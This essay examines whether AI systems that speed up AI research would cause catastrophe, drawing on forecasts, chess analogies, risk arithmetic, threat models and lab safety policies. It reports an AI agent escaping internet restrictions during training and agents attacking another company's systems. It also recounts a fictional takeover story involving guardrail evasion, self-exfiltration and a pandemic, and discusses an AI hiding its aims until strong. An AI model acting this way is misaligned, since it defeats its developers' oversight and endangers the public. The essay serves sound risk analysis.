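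Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten that state or attack it first. Within a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to take over institutions.

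The factor of 470 depends on the follower staying four months behind. If followers also learned to copy the leader ten times faster, the lag would shrink to 12 days and the leader's advantage would still be a factor of 1.9. Companies have an incentive to prevent faster copying, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. A 470-fold advantage in software efficiency also wouldn't make the leader 470 times as powerful. The leader couldn't build 470 times as many ships, and some advances, such as automatic repair of security flaws, might help defenders more than attackers. This mechanism has the least direct evidence of the five because no one has yet had a lead of this kind.

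### Whether safety research would speed up too

AI can also do safety research. The Anthropic agents that beat human experts at weak-to-strong supervision were working on a safety problem, though a computer could score every attempt at it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

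But much of safety research has no score. It is easy to measure whether a model gives the right answer on a test, and much harder to find out whether a far more capable model will behave well when nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full evidence-based argument of the kind airlines and nuclear plants rely on. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If so, developers have to redo some of the work for every generation of models, and faster progress means more generations to get through in the same time.

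People disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research.

In the safeguard example, AI could speed up half the work tenfold. Two years of safety research would then take 13 months, and ten years would take five and a half. On Amodei's view, AI assistance could decide whether there is enough time, while on Lifland's it would help without solving the problem. Neither has a measurement to support his view, because nobody knows how much work is left.

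Companies also choose how much of their AI workforce to put on safety. A company with a million AI researchers could do a great deal of safety work by assigning half of them to it, but might assign very few if it feared losing its lead.

### Narrow gains and broad ones

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capability helps improve the algorithms further. So the feedback loop can run away even if broad capability barely improves.

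Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to narrow capability, and that successive doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. Narrow capability grows at 20 points a year, then 40, then 80. Suppose the same three doublings add four, two and one points to broad capability. Each doubling takes half as long as the last but adds half as much, so broad capability grows at a steady eight points a year.

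Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate narrowly in the near term, mostly in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming, games and mathematics. In September 2026 they wrote that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while making slow progress in messier fields. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof threw the mathematical world into disarray. But Todd found that AI had not yet greatly affected the economy or employment.

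The events of 2026 therefore fit this reply quite well. But hacking is also easy to check, since an attacking program either gets into the system or it doesn't, and AI could practise it in much the same way as mathematics. So even a narrow acceleration would probably include one of the dangers that people most want time to prepare for.

Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is trying to improve its benchmark score and discovers algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would be valuable in almost every field. If that happened, years of slow progress outside mathematics and programming would have falsely reassured people.

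### Slow experiments, slow factories and slow governments

Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that is superhuman at most things might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and compliance with regulations all take time. The superforecasters in METR's survey had similar reasons for doubting that faster AI progress would quickly transform society.

These delays hold back some harms more than others. Mass-producing a new kind of weapon would probably take years because it requires factories. A cyberattack needs no factories, and an engineered virus needs a laboratory but then copies itself. Many defences, however, depend on factories and on the cooperation of large numbers of people. The delays therefore protect well against dangers that need industry, but may make matters worse when only the defence needs it.

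Politics can slow AI development itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would slow progress that depends on new chips more than it would slow a software loop running on chips that companies already have. Slow government also has a drawback, because a legislature that takes two years to approve a data centre may take just as long to pass a safety law.

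### Whether developers would stop

A company that sees its research running out of control can stop. OpenAI, for example, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

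Pausing is more effective than any other remedy in the safeguard example. If the company paused AI development for the 6.6 months the safeguard took, AI would make no progress in that time, instead of five and a half years' worth. A pause also delays more progress when research is faster. At ten times the old pace, an 11-day pause delays progress that used to take 110 days.

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will stop briefly when something visibly goes wrong. OpenAI restarted with stronger controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone still has to give that order. Under the procedures that Fortune describes from August, monitoring software alerts staff within half an hour of detecting something worrying, and staff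 must pause the run unless they can show within another half-hour that it's a false alarm. None of this would help with a fault that the software didn't detect.

A long pause would be much harder, because rivals might carry on. After OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that neither company was stopping. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, but would resume as slowly as possible if China seemed determined to race.

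Amodei prefers a speed limit and proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

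Lifland's modelling suggests that these steps would gain little time. A 14-day wait throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models would come before the critical point, the waits would total only 12 weeks, less than half of what the safeguard in the example would need.

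### What has to go wrong besides speed

Imagine AI progress became ten times faster in a world where every system did what its developers intended, nobody wanted to misuse one, and no country feared its rivals. Safeguards would still fall behind, but they would have little to guard against. People would mostly notice that medical cures came sooner, which would matter a great deal to many of them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later.

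The argument that faster progress will lead to catastrophe therefore needs a further premise: that some AI systems will be misaligned, that some people will misuse them, or that states or companies will come into conflict over them. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that the driver has to stop the car. But the speed is deadly only because of the canyon, and the same driver might be safe on an empty plain.

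Amodei describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, but did little economic damage. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Faster progress would make agents more capable sooner, but it wouldn't by itself make them misaligned. The six-to-twelve-month forecast is Amodei's judgement, and we can't tell from one incident how often more capable agents would behave this way.

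The premise about misuse is the easiest to accept, since people already commit crimes with computers and only a few of them would need access. The incidents of 2026 support the premise about misalignment, though the misalignment they showed does not yet threaten large numbers of people. States have often fought each other, but whether they would fight over AI depends on how large they believe a rival's lead to be.

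Job losses come closest to being a danger that fast AI research could create by itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that economic change may do more harm the faster it happens, as some economists argue it did when Chinese imports rapidly displaced American manufacturing workers. Even perfectly obedient AI could do the same to office workers, without anyone intending harm. But for that to happen, AI would also have to become good at a broad range of jobs, and employers would have to adopt it faster than workers could find new work.

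## The argument that no specific scenario is needed

People who accept the third step of the general claim think they can recognise the danger of faster AI progress without saying whether misalignment, misuse or war would turn it into a catastrophe. They have three arguments for this, which are easy to confuse. The first is an analogy with chess, where a much stronger player will win even though nobody can predict the moves. The second is that disaster could come by many routes, so doubting one of them gives little reason to doubt the danger. The third is that rapid progress raises the chance of many harms at once. Each argument has its own premises, and a person can accept any one while rejecting the other two.

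### What detail does to a story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devotes three chapters to a story about an AI called Sable. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), lists the main steps. Sable gets round its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves.

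Suppose each of these seven steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.8^7, or 21%. An eighth step at 80% would lower it to 17%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. About 85% of the people they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters made it too. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in American–Soviet relations than another group gave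 to such a break for any reason. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture, and so easier to believe, but it cannot make the story more likely.

This is a good reason to distrust Sable's story but not the conclusion it illustrates, because any long sequence of events is unlikely in advance. If a chess player has three reasonable moves on each of 40 turns, there are about 12 billion billion ways to choose them. People bet on who will win, not on a particular sequence of moves. Kraus finds several details of the story implausible, such as that Sable's developers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Yudkowsky and Soares can concede such points because they don't claim that a superintelligence would follow any specific set of steps, as Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains.

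### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The chess argument is much older than the book. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines playing against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Yudkowsky could predict every move Kasparov would make, he could play those moves himself and be at least as good. He can't predict the moves, but he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

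Yudkowsky then replaces Kasparov with a computer that picks its moves at random, giving each move the probability he would have assigned to Kasparov's playing it. On every turn, he is therefore exactly as unsure of the computer's move as he would be of Kasparov's. But he would beat the computer easily, because it would eventually blunder. A strange-looking move by the computer would make him expect to win, whereas one by Kasparov would make him fear he had missed something.

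Being unable to predict an opponent's moves is therefore no reason to expect to lose. Kasparov's victory is predictable because he is trying to win and is very good at it. Yudkowsky has made the same point with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival if the friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the roads. Likewise, Good's inability to guess how future machines will work doesn't by itself show that they will be dangerous. We also need to know something about what they will be trying to do.

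The 2025 book draws a more general distinction between "hard calls", which small changes in the world could overturn, and "easy calls", which are about where a process will end up. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they can predict that someone won't win the lottery, even though they can't say which numbers the person will pick or which will come up. They can also predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though they can't trace each molecule.

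Unlike in chess, nobody steers the outcome in these examples. The ice melts because almost every way the molecules could move leads to that result, and the player loses because almost every ticket does. People know this because they can count lottery tickets and have watched a great deal of ice melt. Nobody has counted the ways that superhuman AI could turn out, or watched any of them happen. The comparison with ice assumes that nearly all paths lead to disaster, which is what the book is trying to prove.

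### The goal, the rules and the pieces

A chess machine has the goal of beating its opponent, but runaway feedback is a process inside companies and has no goal. The chess argument can therefore apply only to the AI systems that the process produces, and only if their goals conflict with what people want, since even an unpredictable grandmaster is no threat to someone on the same side.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition treats understanding and acting as the same thing, and so assumes its conclusion. The criticism is fair but offers little reassurance, because companies are deliberately building agents that act. The harder question is whether those agents would act against people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which favoured survival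 and reproduction but left humans with a craving for ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer overseeing it who could pause it, try out test cases and change the process. The chess argument doesn't help answer the question, because chess players begin with opposed goals.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of the book, points out that both chess players can see the whole board, and that the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. In biology or war, by contrast, even the cleverest planner has to try things and see what happens, which takes time and often goes wrong. But people lack full information too, and a cleverer side might gain more from secrets, new inventions and opportunities for betrayal than it could in chess, which has none of these.

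A common illustration is that someone in the tenth century trying to list every way to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* replies that tenth-century people didn't know the relevant physics, whereas we roughly do, so we can foresee much of what a hostile AI would try. It would need resources and protection, would probably start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet, and would eventually need people or robots to do physical work. Nintil thinks the chess argument has discouraged researchers from studying such plans, because the details seem pointless if the AI will always find a way. This is a good objection to using the argument as a reason to stop thinking about specific plans, since defenders who can't predict every move can still guard the things that almost any plan would require.

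Chess players also begin with equal forces. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared a war between humanity and advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested that comparison by playing the program Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. titotal's rating is about 1100 and Stockfish's is about 3549, which implies roughly one chance in 1.3 million of titotal winning a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games, and without a rook it won nearly all of them.

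Newer programs have changed that. In 2025, an engine tuned to play without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in a series of very fast games, as McShane reports in *Man and machine* (2025). By that December, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), related programs playing without a rook were beating grandmasters by wide margins. A person needed to be nearly as good as an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, to win as often as they lost in fast games against a version playing without its queen.

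An amateur easily beat one program that was missing its queen, while a very strong player is only an even match for another program with the same handicap. The faster games explain some of the difference, since they give a person less time to think. But the newer engines are also designed to play from behind, which probably makes them a better model of an AI that starts with few resources and has learned how people make mistakes. Their results weaken titotal's example without refuting the main point that some disadvantages, such as having only a king, are too large for any amount of skill to overcome.

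Nobody knows what the real-world equivalent of a queen would be. An AI that people caught early would depend on them for electricity and hardware, and would face every army on Earth. Readers of titotal's post replied that people would have to outwit an AI to catch it early, and that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. It might also not need to fight for resources if people had already given them to it.

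Understanding AI suggests that a person could avoid losing to a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. People could likewise ask other AI systems for help, so they would face the best AI with advice from the second-best. How much this helps depends on the gap in ability between the two, which runaway feedback could widen. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could keep the advisers on their side, since nobody would know how to steer those systems either.

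The chess argument establishes that we should expect to lose to an AI system that is far more capable than everyone opposing it, has enough resources to start with and has a goal incompatible with human survival, even if we can't imagine how it would win. But the argument gives no reason to think that AI research will produce such a system.

### Many routes and shared premises

The researcher Kaj Sotala has a different reason for not relying on one scenario. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala agrees with critics that the usual takeover story contains too many specific details, and lists alternatives to each of them. An AI might escape from its developers, but a company might also release it to keep up with competitors, or a terrorist might release it. It could even stay where it was and effectively run a corporation, because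 its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk a job by ignoring it. According to the publisher's abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that Sotala was summarising, any one of the many ways for things to go wrong could lead to disaster.

Having more than one way to accomplish each step can make success much more likely. In the seven-step story, each step had an 80% chance of success, which gave a 21% chance of completing all seven. If the AI has two independent ways to accomplish each step, and each way works 80% of the time, the chance of completing a step rises to 96% and the chance of completing all seven rises to 75%.

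The same applies to whole routes to disaster. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total chance of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Ruling out one of them lowers the total only to 34%, so refuting a single scenario is much weaker evidence against the overall danger than it seems.

But the routes are rarely independent. Suppose that all five require an AI whose aims conflict with people's, and that such an AI has a 20% chance of existing. If it exists and each route then has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 41%, so the overall chance is 20% of 41%, or 8.2%. The table shows how the overall chance depends on the number of routes and on how likely the shared premise is.

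| Routes, at 10% each if the premise holds | Premise certain | Premise 50% likely | Premise 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% | 18% |

The total probability can never exceed the probability of the premise the routes share, however many routes someone adds. If that premise has a 20% probability, adding fifteen routes to the first five raises the total by less than ten percentage points, whereas becoming certain of the premise would raise it by 33. A long list of scenarios can therefore hide the fact that the conclusion depends entirely on one or two assumptions.

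The routes can also overlap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans, and notes that more than one could happen. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired power might then find a way to increase it suddenly. If five routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 10% if they always happen together, 41% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can happen together. Anyone who adds up scenarios therefore has to say how they are related.

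Some safeguards target what the routes have in common. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast language models constantly read the outputs and memories of more capable systems, which could expose almost any kind of plotting. Better security at biology laboratories would block only the routes that involve them. Knowing the specific route therefore matters least for precautions against something that most routes require.

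Adding misuse and war to the takeover scenarios makes the conclusion depend less on misalignment. A terrorist can use AI to design a virus even if the AI isn't misaligned, and two governments can go to war over an AI that works perfectly. If the claim is about runaway feedback, though, every scenario still assumes that AI progress will accelerate sharply. Sotala's argument shows that refuting one scenario leaves most of the danger intact, as long as the others don't share its flaw, but it can't show how large the danger was to begin with.

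### Feedback as a risk factor

Rapid progress could also raise the risk of many harms at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research might fit a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face momentous, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, competition for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. AI could also greatly improve people's lives and help them make better collective decisions. The argument assumes only that people would handle some of these problems worse if they all arrived together, so it doesn't depend on a hostile AI or any particular scenario.

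Suppose five independent dangers each have a 2% chance of occurring over some period. The chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. If faster progress doubles each danger's probability, that chance rises to 18.5%, and nobody needs to know which danger will occur to reach this conclusion. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed seem to reason this way.

Doctors often act on risk factors. In the 1950s, researchers learned that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing large numbers of smokers with nonsmokers. This was well before anyone understood how smoking causes cancer, but a smoker had good reason to quit without knowing which cell would become cancerous. Nobody can compare societies that went through an intelligence explosion with societies that didn't, so the evidence that fast progress is a risk factor consists of arguments about why safeguards would fall behind and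 examples from slower changes.

People also can't estimate the size of a danger from a risk factor without knowing the risk it multiplies. If each of the five dangers began at one in a million, doubling them would raise the total from about five in a million to about ten in a million, which would not justify much alarm. To find out whether the true figure is closer to 2% or to one in a million, people have to examine particular dangers and ask how each could happen. The risk-factor argument therefore still needs scenarios, even though it doesn't depend on any particular one.

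Speed could even lower the total risk by getting people through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose that AI will pose a 1% risk of catastrophe each year for ten years, until defences improve. The total risk is then about 9.6%. If progress went ten times faster, the period might last only one year, and people would be safer overall unless the risk in that year was higher than 9.6%. But the period only gets shorter if defences speed up as much as everything else. If they take as long as before, people spend most of the ten years with more powerful AI. Whether runaway feedback is a risk factor at all therefore depends on how far defences would lag behind.

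### Danger without runaway feedback

Some of the people most worried about AI don't think the danger depends on feedback. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call an explosion decently likely but say their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses people. "It doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly," they write. A fast takeoff would mean people have to act sooner.

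They also point out that abilities can jump without any feedback loop. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, with no extra module for engineering, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI might likewise improve steadily until it gained one missing ability, such as long-term memory. If so, slow, regular progress on a graph would not rule out a sudden change in what AI could do. But one comparison between two species can't show how likely this is.

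Nintil reaches a similar conclusion by removing assumptions. It describes an AI that can barely improve itself, invents no radically new technology, and manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. The AI is still dangerous because it thinks perhaps a hundred times faster than a person, forgets nothing and plans better. Nintil argues that the case for danger should use as few premises as possible, which produces a smaller set of risks but a stronger argument. The danger still depends on the AI's surroundings. The AI is dangerous in a world where it can rent computers anonymously and pass for a person online, but it would be harmless in the middle of the Amazon jungle and could do little in seventeenth-century London.

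Sotala argues that an AI could cause a disaster without being superintelligent, because it needs only the abilities that the disaster requires, such as hacking or designing diseases. Ordinary human intelligence can be enough, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Sotala also counts disasters short of a takeover, including any that kills at least ten million people. If there are several AI systems, one might attack even though it expects to fail, because it thinks a rival will attack first if it waits. Of Sotala's four example scenarios, only the classic takeover involves an intelligence explosion.

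In the book's story, too, Sable starts the pandemic before it becomes a superintelligence. Salib, who doubts that AI would want to improve itself, notes that even without self-improvement, AI could hack computers or deceive people, and terrorists could misuse it. Salib concludes that if self-improvement is unlikely, regulators should pay more attention to these other dangers.

Vladimir Nesov made a broader version of this point in a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). Nesov believed that advanced AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, but called it "one more thing to make the problem urgent, but still one among many". Human values could also lose their influence over the future in a slow, orderly way, for example if people kept modifying their own minds until their descendants cared about different things. That loss would be just as hard to reverse.

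On this view, runaway feedback can make a bad outcome more likely or bring it sooner, but the outcome could happen without it. That seems right for misuse, since a criminal could use a dangerous AI model no matter how quickly its developers built it.

For misaligned AI, speed may matter more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. They argue that developers won't be able to learn from experience how to control a superintelligence, because methods that work on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI that can. They compare this to building a spacecraft for Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't explain why there would be a sharp divide between weaker AI and AI that could kill everyone, and suspects they assume AI will improve sharply past some threshold. If it improved gradually, developers could correct some failures while they were still survivable.

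Even if progress were slow, there would still be a first system able to overpower people, and it might behave well until it was confident of success. But by then developers would have practised on systems almost as capable. They wouldn't get that practice if there were runaway feedback or a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. How quickly AI improves could therefore affect whether people survive as well as how soon they need to act.

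Suppose an explosion has a 40% chance of happening, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it does and 10% if AI becomes superhuman gradually instead. The total chance of catastrophe is then 16%, and proof that no explosion was coming would lower it to 10%. If catastrophe could happen only through an explosion, the total would be 10%, and the same proof would lower it to zero. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence of diminishing returns in AI research reassures people who worry only about an explosion much more than people who also worry about gradual progress.

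## The objection that the claim is too abstract to be a threat model

Critics object that runaway feedback is too abstract to be a threat model. Security engineers use threat models to get from a general worry to particular defences, but someone who agrees that faster AI progress would raise many risks may still not know what to do about it.

### What a threat model has to contain

The security engineer Adam Shostack's four questions for threat modelling start with what a team is building and what could go wrong. The first is easy to answer for runaway feedback. A company is using its AI models to help build their successors. The answer to the second is that progress could become too fast, but an engineer would then ask who or what does the damage, and to whom. If nobody can say, the only option is to slow everything down, and nobody can check whether a defence works against an attack that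 hasn't been described.

European regulators want similar detail. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, asks developers to write scenarios for each serious risk and trace how a model could cause the harm. Every developer who signs has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters listed the automation of AI research separately, as a capability that could contribute to such risks.

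The table compares the general claim with the parts of a threat model.

| Part | What the general claim offers | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI systems doing research inside AI companies | Yes |
| Pathway | Progress outruns safeguards, and then something goes wrong | First half only |
| Conditions | High returns to research, short generation times, safeguards that take calendar time | For acceleration, not for harm |
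| Warning signs | Improvements that come sooner or get larger without more staff or compute | For acceleration, not for harm |
| Countermeasures | Pauses, waiting periods between models, reports on generation times | Only those that slow the loop |

OpenAI had most of a real threat model after one of its agents got around the company's internet restrictions in September 2026. The source was an agent in training, the pathway was a gap in the restrictions, and the condition was a live internet connection. Attempts to reach blocked sites were a warning sign, and cutting the connection was a countermeasure. Nobody had to consider runaway feedback to identify any of these. The feedback matters only because it might make the next agent able to find another gap sooner than the company expects.

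### Formal models, and where they stop

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that people who predicted an AI catastrophe had published no formal model for others to examine, whereas climate scientists had published many. Writing a formal model requires stating every assumption, so a critic can change one and check whether the conclusion still follows.

Economists had already modelled the automation of research before then. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which it would make growth explosive. Researchers have published many more such models since Cowen wrote, and critics have used them in the way he wanted. Trammell, for example, dropped the assumption that a trillion researchers can divide up their work as well as a thousand can, and found that an r above 1 no longer guaranteed an explosion.

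But these models calculate software efficiency, economic output or some measure of capability, and none has a variable for harm. Charles Jones did include extinction in a 2024 model of how much risk a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth, but he assumed its probability instead of deriving it from anything AI systems do. Cowen's complaint therefore still holds for catastrophe, though no longer for acceleration.

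Lacking a formal model of AI catastrophe is a smaller problem than not knowing how one would happen. A bank can buy a safe without an equation for burglary because it knows what burglars do. Similarly, someone who knew the pathway to an AI catastrophe could start on defences without a formal model, and a model would add little if it rested on a guess about the pathway.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating intelligence as a single quantity that AI keeps gaining until it overpowers us. They think we should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better technology. A system could likewise become more capable without becoming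 more powerful, if people don't give it the means to act.

This objection doesn't refute the claim about acceleration, because the loop needs only more research output, not more intelligence in general. It is a stronger objection to the claim about danger, because a very capable AI can still have almost no power if, for example, it invents excellent training methods but can send its results only to a human reviewer.

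Companies are not keeping their systems in that position. By Anthropic's figures, the share of work done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so the company is handing over power along with the work. The danger could therefore still be real, but the objection does identify a condition that the general claim leaves out, which is what developers allow their systems to do. It also suggests countermeasures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established methods of control, such as monitoring a system and giving it access only to what it needs, which a company can use without predicting how fast its research will go.

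### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Any improvement loop needs a signal for deciding which changes to keep, and an automated loop uses that signal in place of a person's judgement. Programs can check whether code passes a test better than they can judge whether a research question was worth asking. Getting better at work that a computer can grade therefore doesn't show that a system is getting better at everything its own improvement requires.

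Salvaggio also uses the microphone and loudspeaker, but to warn about repetition. The howl contains none of the variety of the original sound, and he fears that many copies of one model, left to themselves, would similarly settle on the same few tasks and ideas. He cites the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which he describes as repeating themselves into a microphone. The description is only partly right, since the agents did stick to a failing approach after their AI reviewer had rejected it many times, but had earlier dropped reasonable ideas too quickly.

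The whole research operation improves, including its people, models and chips, so a company doesn't need to settle what a self is. The growth equations describe the operation's output and have no term for a self. People also still supply much of the judgement that Salvaggio finds missing. This reply weakens as a company automates more, because the company then relies more on the signals and less on people's judgement. In Epoch AI's experiment, a signal went wrong on a small scale when models repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score.

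His question is also useful to anyone trying to measure the loop, because the answer depends on where they draw its boundary. To use invented numbers, an agent that rewrites its own harness might have a gain of 0.3, the company that runs it a gain of 0.9, and the whole industry, whose members copy one another, a gain of 1.1. One person could then say that self-improvement is dying out and another that it is running away, and both would be right about the loop they had in mind. A claim about runaway feedback is indeed too vague to test if it doesn't specify which loop it is about.

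### What would count against the claim

Some sceptics suspect that nothing could count against the claim. If AI progress slows, believers can say that the explosion will come later, and if it speeds up without a disaster, they can say that the disaster will come later. This suspicion is most justified for people who think AI will be equally dangerous at any speed, because no measurement of speed could change their minds.

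But measurements of acceleration can either support the claim or count against it. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A ratio close to one would have been evidence against a strong feedback loop, and would have surprised these forecasters less than the doubling did. Cotra's extrapolation can also be refuted, because it includes dates.

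Companies have tried to state in advance what would count as dangerous acceleration, but OpenAI's early attempt mainly described a mechanism. Its 2023 framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, warned of a model whose improvements make it capable of more improvements, until a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The warning didn't include a way to tell whether such a burst had begun.

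The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or the ability to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At double the 2024 pace it would take ten weeks, so a company could be moving as fast as METR thinks Anthropic is and still be far from the Critical level.

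Under the same framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a causal pathway to severe harm. For self-improvement, the harm OpenAI describes is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its oversight to identify and deal with them. This repeats the general claim, so the pathway is still as vague as before, even though OpenAI made the speed measurable.

### How Anthropic defines its threshold

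Anthropic set a lower bar in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, is not close to that.

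The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. The automation of research, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. This last condition depends most on judgement. It also comes closest to a test for runaway feedback, because a single doubling that then levelled off wouldn't meet it.

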